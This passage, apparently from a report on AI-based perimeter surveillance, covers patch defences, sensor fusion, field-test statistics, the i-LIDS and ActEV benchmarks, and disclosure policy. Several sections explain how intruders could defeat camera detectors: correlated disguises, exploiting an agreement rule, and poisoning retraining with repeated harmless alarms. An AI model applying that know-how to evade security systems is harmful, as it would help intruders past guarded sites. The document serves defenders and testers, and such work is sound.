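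A certified defence can also do worse than an uncertified one against attacks that people use. When Zheng and colleagues tested one published patch against YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 32% to 69%, while the uncertified NutNet raised it to 87%. ObjectSeeker's guarantee would still hold against a new attack, for the objects it covers and within the limits it assumes, but NutNet could do much worse.

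An attacker who knows the limits can exceed them, for example with a larger pattern or a second patch. In a test on 200 images, Xiang and colleagues tried masking for two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, and could guarantee detection of only 5.1% of objects with patches on them. The proof also doesn't cover patterns that create false objects. ObjectSeeker might make such attacks easier, because a false box can come from any of the masked pictures that still show the patch. ObjectSeeker gives no protection from fog or a full-body disguise, because the detector must still recognise the part of the person left visible after masking.

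### When two sensors must agree

Dela Cruz and colleagues note that a defence that works for one sensor or one kind of pattern often fails for another, and they recommend combining several partial defences. A second sensor is one of the most useful additions because it can help with weather and plain disguises as well as printed patterns. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' alarms.

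In a hypothetical example, each of two sensors detects 90% of intruders and has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any minute. If their errors are independent, the chance that both detect an intruder is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The chance that both give a false alarm in the same minute is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396.

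| Rule | Intruders detected | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 29 |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.6 |
| Either is enough | 99% | 57 |
| Both must agree, with lower thresholds | 94% | 14 |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the misses, from 10% to 19%. Accepting an alarm from either sensor cuts misses to 1% but doubles the false alarms. The last row assumes that lower thresholds raise each sensor's detection probability to 97% and its chance of a false alarm in any minute to 10%. Requiring agreement at these thresholds gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either sensor alone at its original setting.

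SAPIENT, a British demonstration system for protecting military bases and similar sites, uses this last approach. *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, by Thomas, Marshall and colleagues, describes 13 sensors placed around a fenced area: two steerable cameras, three thermal cameras, four radars and four laser scanners. Each sensor analyses its own data and sends short reports of what it has found, where, and with what confidence. Designers usually set sensors to report only detections above 50% confidence, but some of these started at 20%. Central software then suppresses alarms that don't fit the reports from other sensors.

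In the hardest scenario, people attacked from both sides. A thermal camera and the laser scanners detected two of them crawling towards the fence. The attackers also disabled a radar, a laser scanner and a thermal camera, leaving one side unprotected. All three sensors reported the tampering, and the central software turned another camera and radar towards the gap. Those two still had to turn back to the entrance from time to time, which left brief gaps in coverage at both places.

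Thomas and colleagues write that the system performed very well, but they did not seek or collect performance figures. They concede that a real site is unlikely to have so many overlapping sensors. The demonstration is good evidence that such a network can combine reports and cover for lost sensors, but it gives no detection probability or false-alarm rate.

The multiplication in the table assumes that the two sensors miss intruders independently, which is false when something affects both. Suppose a disguise used on 8% of visits hides the intruder from both sensors, and on other visits each sensor independently detects him 97.8% of the time. Each sensor still detects 90% of intruders overall. But accepting a detection from either sensor catches 92% of them rather than 99%, because both sensors miss anyone using the disguise. Neither rule in the table would detect an intruder who used it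 every time. Some garments and patches do work on visible and thermal cameras together, though the evidence so far suggests they are less effective than patterns made for one sensor.

False alarms can share a cause too. If deer set off both sensors and account for half of each one's false alarms, requiring both sensors to agree leaves about 14.5 false alarms a day instead of 0.6.

The rule for combining the sensors also determines how many of them an attacker has to fool. If both must detect a person before the alarm sounds, a printed shirt that fools the visible-light camera is enough to hide its wearer, even if the thermal camera detects him perfectly. If either sensor can raise the alarm alone, he has to fool both. Requiring agreement to reduce false alarms therefore makes deliberate hiding easier. It also makes it harder to flood the guards with false alarms, because the attacker has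 to trigger both sensors instead of one.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign. This would catch the man in the shirt, but in the example above the sensors would also disagree about 56 times a day with no intruder present. Alerting a guard each time would bring back nearly all the false alarms that the agreement rule removed.

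Using different types of sensor is the best of these defences against plain disguises and bad weather. Thermal cameras can work in darkness and smoke, and laser scanners measure size and shape regardless of colour. A radar or laser scanner would have had a good chance of detecting a cardboard box moving across open ground. But SAPIENT's laser scanners discard detections they classify as insignificant, and the central software can't recover data they don't send. If a scanner was trained to recognise only people and vehicles, it might discard the box for the same reason a camera would.

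### Tracks that end in the open

The system can also check whether detections are consistent over time, which needs only software. A person who has walked steadily across an empty strip for five seconds can't vanish in the middle of it. If his track ends there, the system can raise an alert or point another camera at the spot. This works against clothing that the wearer activates only after the camera has detected him, and against an ordinary patch that starts to work when he turns. It also helps when he drops into a ditch or fog covers him.

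Raising an alarm when a track breaks causes some false alarms, because detectors also lose people and animals for harmless reasons. Tracks that begin in the open are less useful as a warning, because a shadow mistaken for a man can also start one. An attacker who knows about the check can hide before entering the camera's view, as the Marines under the box did, so that there is no track to break.

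Software can also check whether a detected object is physically plausible. SAPIENT's steerable cameras estimate a detected person's size from his position on the ground and compare it with normal human proportions to reduce false alarms. This check might reject a real person who is rolling or crouching under a load, and an opponent can do either on purpose.

### Retraining for one site

Retraining a detector on labelled pictures from its own cameras mainly takes staff time. It helps with unfamiliar scenes, as it did for Maven in Ukraine, but is a weak defence against patterns computed to fool the detector. A short retraining usually leaves most of the detector's weights close to their original values, so a pattern computed on the public version would probably still work to some extent. An attacker with a copy of the retrained version could compute a new pattern.

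Retraining can also add errors if the labels come from alarms that guards have dismissed. A detector trained on the judgement of the South Korean soldiers who mistook a man in a river for debris would have learned to ignore similar swimmers. An opponent could exploit this by repeatedly setting off alarms with something harmless until the detector learns to ignore it, then using its appearance as a disguise. Having a second person check a sample of dismissed alarms before they enter the training data would reduce the risk but add to the staff's workload.

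## How to test a sentry system in the field

A site owner who retrains a detector or adds a second sensor has to test the system on site, because published scores can't show whether the change has helped at a particular fence. This means sending people towards the fence and counting how many cause an alarm, then leaving the system running long enough to count its false alarms. Both counts need far more trials than a typical demonstration includes.

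A benchmark usually tests only the detector, on recorded images. It leaves out where the cameras point, how the tracker behaves and what the guard does with the alarm. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes between testing a single AI element, such as target detection, testing a complete system, and testing a system together with its operator. A sentry system needs all three, because the detector can be right while the alert goes to the wrong person.

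The study committee found that the Air Force's established test procedures don't carry over directly to AI. It gives no fixed number of tests, because how many are enough depends on the urgency, the risks and what users need. It expects users to compare any AI system with what they had before. At a fence, that means running the old sensors alongside the new ones during the test, so that both face the same intruders and weather.

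### Fifty-nine detections in a row

If a system misses a share *q* of intruders and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 0.05:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 10%, and after 300 it could still be about 1%. To claim a detection probability of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 straight detections, because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05 and 0.95^58 is just above it.

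The same figure appears in *Gathering Performance Data* (2010), a set of course slides from Sandia National Laboratories, which tests perimeter sensors for the US government. According to the slides, a claim of 90% needs 29 straight detections, and a claim of 95% needs 93 trials if the tester allows one miss. A short demonstration proves little. In the slides' example, four detections in five trials is a rate of 80%, but at 95% confidence it supports a detection probability of only 34%. The same reasoning gives the upper limit of 31% for the eight undetected Marines.

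Such a strict test also rejects good systems. A system that detects 99% of intruders has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. Running 93 trials and allowing one miss raises that chance to 76%, which is fairer to the seller and tests the claim just as strictly.

Repeating a failed test undermines the result. A system with a true detection probability of 90% has about a 5% chance of detecting 29 people in a row. If the seller can try ten times and report only the best run, the chance of reporting a perfect run is 38%. Even a planned second chance lowers the confidence a test provides. One plan in the Sandia slides is meant to show 85% detection with 85% confidence. A machine passes if it detects 12 intruders out of 12. If it detects 11, it gets another nine trials and must pass them all. Counting both ways of passing, a machine that detects exactly 85% of intruders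 would pass about 21% of the time, so the confidence is nearer 79%.

The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange because a detector that misses someone once tends to miss them again. Suppose six people each approach the fence ten times, and the results for any one person have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 trials are then equivalent to 60 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5), or about 11, independent trials. If the detector misses no one, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 24%, compared with 5% for 60 independent trials.

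### One average for four kinds of approach

A detection probability applies only to the conditions of the test. The following invented results come from 100 approaches to one fence.

| Condition | Trials | Detected | Lowest detection probability compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, clear day | 60 | 60 | 95% |
| Walking, clear night | 25 | 24 | 82% |
| Crawling, clear night | 10 | 7 | 39% |
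| Walking, fog | 5 | 1 | 1% |

The system detected 92 of the 100 people, but that rate depends mostly on how many trials took place on clear days. Replacing the five trials in fog with five more in sunshine could raise it. A buyer needs the results for each condition, including the number of trials.

In Sandia's examples, the number of test conditions grows quickly. The testers used two units of one indoor-type motion sensor and varied the person's size, speed and posture and whether the person walked or crawled. Each set of tests covered 36 directions of approach, and the plan called for 63 sets, or 2,268 tests. When a large person crawled towards the sensor, the average detection range was 9.2 (apparently in feet), but individual results varied from 2.9 to 16.4, so the average would be little use to someone deciding how far apart to place the sensors.

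In a radar test from the same slides, people walked in 36 directions, 30 times in some but only five times in most. Thirty detections in a row would support a detection probability of at least 90% for that direction, while five would support only 55%. Testers can reasonably concentrate trials on the most likely routes, as long as they don't report equal confidence for every route.

*Gathering Performance Data* recommends measuring the strength of the sensor's signal as well as whether it raised an alarm. For a trained detector, the equivalent is to record the confidence scores. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds a crawling person in all 20 trials. If its scores were between 0.51 and 0.55, a slightly darker evening might make it miss the person. Scores around 0.9 would be more reassuring, although a computed pattern or an unfamiliar posture could still lower them.

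Performance also depends on the site, and sixty trials at one fence, however well run, sample only one site. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector performs acceptably at 90% of new sites, a supplier would need to test it at 29 randomly chosen sites, none of them used in development, and have it perform acceptably at all of them. Few suppliers could afford that, but testing at even three unfamiliar sites would be more informative than running another thousand approaches at the supplier's own test ground.

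### A year of weather

A field test has to last long enough to cover seasonal changes. Sandia's slides allow 3 to 12 months for performance testing, followed by tests at the site to measure the effects of foliage, weather and local procedures. When the Home Office began building its video library, *CCTV image library established* (Howell, 2005) reported that testing a camera system in enough environments and weather could take up to a year, by which time newer technology had often overtaken it.

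That problem is worse for trained detectors, because a supplier may update the model several times a year. One partial solution is to record all the video from the field trials and run each new version of the software on it. This shows within days whether the update misses anyone the old version found. New trials are still needed, because the recordings don't include new camera positions or approaches nobody has tried.

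Equipment also needs checking between full tests. Sandia's slides suggest simple checks on every shift, for example of a quarter of a perimeter's sectors. With three shifts a day, these would cover every sector within 32 hours. They provide almost no evidence about the detection probability, but they would probably have revealed the disabled motion detection at the Jeju naval base.

### Counting false alarms over time

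The 3/*n* rule also works for false alarms, with days of camera footage in place of trials. If a system runs for *T* camera-days without a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*T* per camera per day. An owner with 100 cameras who can tolerate ten false alarms a day needs a rate of at most 0.1 per camera per day. Thirty camera-days without a false alarm would show this, and ten cameras could record that much in three days.

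A test run over three calm days in June misses snow, autumn gales and most of the animals that visit in a year. False alarms cluster, so one camera next to a tree may produce more than all the others combined. A useful report therefore gives the number of false alarms for each camera on each day, along with the weather.

The detection threshold has to stay the same when measuring detections and false alarms. Otherwise, a seller could set it low while people approach the fence and high while testers count false alarms from birds, making both results look good. Sandia advises choosing the least sensitive setting that still gives the required detection probability, then measuring false alarms at that setting.

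### Britain's hidden footage

The i-LIDS benchmark, Britain's video library for testing sentry software, addresses some of these problems by keeping part of its footage secret. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011) describes three sets of footage, each about 24 hours long, for each standard type of scene. Manufacturers could use two sets to develop and check their products. Government testers kept the third and ran each candidate system on it themselves.

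In the footage of the sterile zone between two fences, actors ran, crawled, rolled like logs, dragged themselves along the ground and walked with a ladder. The footage also includes rain, snow, fog, foxes, bats, rabbits, insects on the lens and shadows through the fence. A system had ten seconds to raise an alarm after a person appeared. These tests cover a much wider range of approaches than most experiments on printed patterns, which use people walking.

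The testers combined the results into one score:

F1 = (α + 1) × *r* × *p* / (*r* + α × *p*)

Here *r* is recall (the share of intrusions detected), *p* is precision (the share of alarms that were genuine), and α sets how much recall counts. α was 0.65 for systems that alert a guard and 75 for systems that only start a recording, because false alarms matter less when nobody has to respond at once.

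Suppose one system detects 99% of intruders but half its alarms are false, while another detects only 70% and has no false alarms. With α at 0.65, the first scores 0.62 and the second 0.86. With α at 75, they score 0.98 and 0.70. A buyer who considers a missed intruder far worse than a false alarm might prefer the first system despite its lower guard-alert score. That buyer would need to see recall and precision separately.

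Precision also depends on how many intrusions the actors staged. A system that raises 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones in a day of video has a precision of 90%. At a fence with one intruder every 100 days, the same 10 false alarms a day would mean that only about one alarm in 1,000 was real. A test on 24 hours of footage covers only one camera-day, so a system that raises no false alarms during the test could still raise up to three per camera per day in use.

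Manufacturers could also tune a system separately for each camera view in the benchmark. The hidden footage tested whether the software could handle new events in those views, but it couldn't show how the system would perform at an unfamiliar fence. *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video* (Mahendrarajah, 2011) reports that manufacturers won their approvals on uncompressed video, whereas real systems often compress it.

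The public could learn which products had passed, but not the score required to pass. The Home Office stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, though the testing organisation BRE continued to offer evaluations commercially.

### Known and unknown facilities

Activities in Extended Video (ActEV), an American series of evaluations, tested software at places its developers hadn't seen. *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (Godil, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier round at a known facility. NIST, the US standards institute, ran ten teams' software on its own computers, using 140 hours of video withheld from the teams. The video came from a training centre where over 100 actors performed, and the software had to find 37 activities, such as a person entering a vehicle or abandoning a package.

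For each activity, NIST measured false alarms by adding up how long the software wrongly reported the activity and dividing by the length of video in which it didn't occur. A value of 0.02 means about 29 minutes of false detections per camera per day. If each lasted ten seconds, that one activity would produce about 173 a day. The measure shows how much useless video a reviewer would have to watch, but a guard who must respond to each alarm also needs to know how many there are.

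*Argus++* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reports results from the 2021 evaluations at both known and unknown facilities. The table shows the average share of activities that five teams' systems missed at that false-alarm level. Yu and colleagues built the Argus++ system.

| System or team | Known facility | Unknown facility |
|---|---|---|
| Argus++ | 34% | 54% |
| UCF | 38% | 54% |
| UMD | 45% | 59% |
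| Visym Labs | 46% | 56% |
| IBM-Purdue | 49% | 55% |

Nine teams appear in both sets of results, and all nine missed more at the unknown facility, by 13 percentage points on average. The facilities may also have differed in difficulty, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Recognising that someone is stealing an object is much harder than detecting a person, so these miss rates aren't estimates of how many intruders a sentry would miss. But a buyer who saw only the known-facility results would have thought Argus++ considerably better than IBM-Purdue's system, although the two were almost equal at the unknown facility.

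Later rounds lacked some of these safeguards. NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* returned to the known facility, and participants ran their software on their own computers, using test video that had been available since 2022. The rules forbade them to look through the video for answers, but NIST had to trust them to comply. The 2024 round did count separate false alarms, and compared systems at a rate of 0.1 false alarms per minute, or 144 per day of video.

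### Letting the opponents improvise

None of these tests included an opponent trying to find a weakness. In its slides, Sandia advises testers to assume a skilful and cautious adversary, and lists deception among the methods to consider. A field test should include a team that can choose its own clothes, props, route and time, as the Marines did.

The team's results need different treatment from those of the fixed trials. If the team tries 20 ideas and two get past the system, the detection probability is not 90%, because a real intruder would use one of the two that worked. The testers should repeat each successful method many times, with different people, to measure how serious the weakness is. They should also mix in ordinary walkers to confirm that the sensors are working.

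The guards shouldn't know when a test will happen. If they expect ten intruders in an afternoon, they will watch the screens more carefully than on an ordinary night. Tests must also be rare, because people find rare targets much less reliably than common ones. But at one test a week, 59 trials would take more than a year, so an owner will probably have to test the equipment many times and accept a rougher estimate of how well the guards perform.

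Defences against computed patterns have also been tested against weak attacks. DARPA's *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme started from the view that most defences worked only against particular attacks and that researchers often judged them with simplistic measures. Its teams built Armory, software for repeating the same attack on different defences and then varying the conditions, and released APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches against object detectors.

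According to DARPA (2021), developers often believed that a defence would work against a range of attacks, but then found that it failed when the attack changed slightly. Google researchers on the programme therefore published a set of deliberately flawed defences so that evaluators could practise finding faults. A site owner could similarly disable one sensor in secret before a test. If the opposing team misses that gap, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

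GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a DARPA official, Turek, as saying that the programme had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Armory can show whether a defence fails under a known attack, but it can't reproduce field conditions such as fog, tired guards or cardboard-box disguises.

### Tests without published numbers

The US Army was testing target-recognition software for drones in 2026. Its C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, had tried the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to improve it, according to ExecutiveGov. The Army trains the models on pictures from a range of environments so that they can find camouflaged targets, and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

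Trying the software with soldiers is sensible, but once engineers have adapted it to a unit's needs and terrain, testing it with that unit can't show how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Yuma is in a desert, the kind of terrain where Project Maven did best before it struggled in jungle and snow, so a good result there wouldn't show how the software performs in a wet forest.

In a three-week assessment that ended in July 2026, soldiers at Fort Benning in Georgia tested the Bumblebee V2, a small drone by Perennial Autonomy that uses automatic target recognition to hunt other drones. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley* reports that Rowley, the senior enlisted adviser to the task force running the work, thought the recognition software was "trending in the right direction" but needed more work. Soldiers and the company also kept changing the system, which helps development.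 But trials from the first and third weeks may have tested different versions, and combining their results wouldn't give a detection probability for either.

Neither account gives a detection rate, a number of trials or a false-alarm count. The American public can look up how often university software missed someone opening a car door at a training centre, but has no such figure for either of these military systems and its targets.

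### Who should see the failure rates

Armies have good reason to keep some results secret, since an intruder could learn from published results which weather to wait for and which disguises to try. Keeping test footage secret also stops suppliers from tuning their products to it.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, argued for openness by pointing to cryptography, which improved because outsiders could try to break it. The comparison supports sharing test methods and letting independent teams attack a product, but it is a weaker argument for publishing every failure immediately. A cipher's design can be public because its security rests on a key that users can change. A detector has no such key, so a disguise that fools one copy may fool them all until the supplier retrains the detector.

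Secrecy can also hide more from buyers than from opponents. Anyone planning an intrusion can buy a commercial camera and experiment with it, or watch how guards respond to false alarms at a real fence. A school district usually can't run hundreds of trials before signing a contract, and vendors of school gun detection publish no independently checked accuracy figures. NIST forbids ActEV participants to advertise their rankings or to compare themselves publicly with other teams without consent. This prevents misleading claims but leaves buyers dependent on the summaries NIST chooses to publish.

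The case for publishing results is stronger for products on general sale. An independent tester could publish the detection probability for broad conditions such as night, fog and crawling, along with the number of trials and the false alarms per camera per day. It could tell the supplier and existing customers about any specific disguise that worked, and withhold the details from everyone else until the supplier had time to retrain and retest the detector. Buyers could see from the published figures whether the product misses one in ten people in fog or nine in ten, and intruders would learn little, since fog obviously makes people harder to see.

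A military site should keep its blind spots and the methods that defeated its sensors secret, but a body independent of both the supplier and the commanders who bought the system still needs to see them. According to Yang, the South Korean Joint Chiefs counted their system's false alarms to justify buying a new one, which is a poor substitute for a regular independent count.
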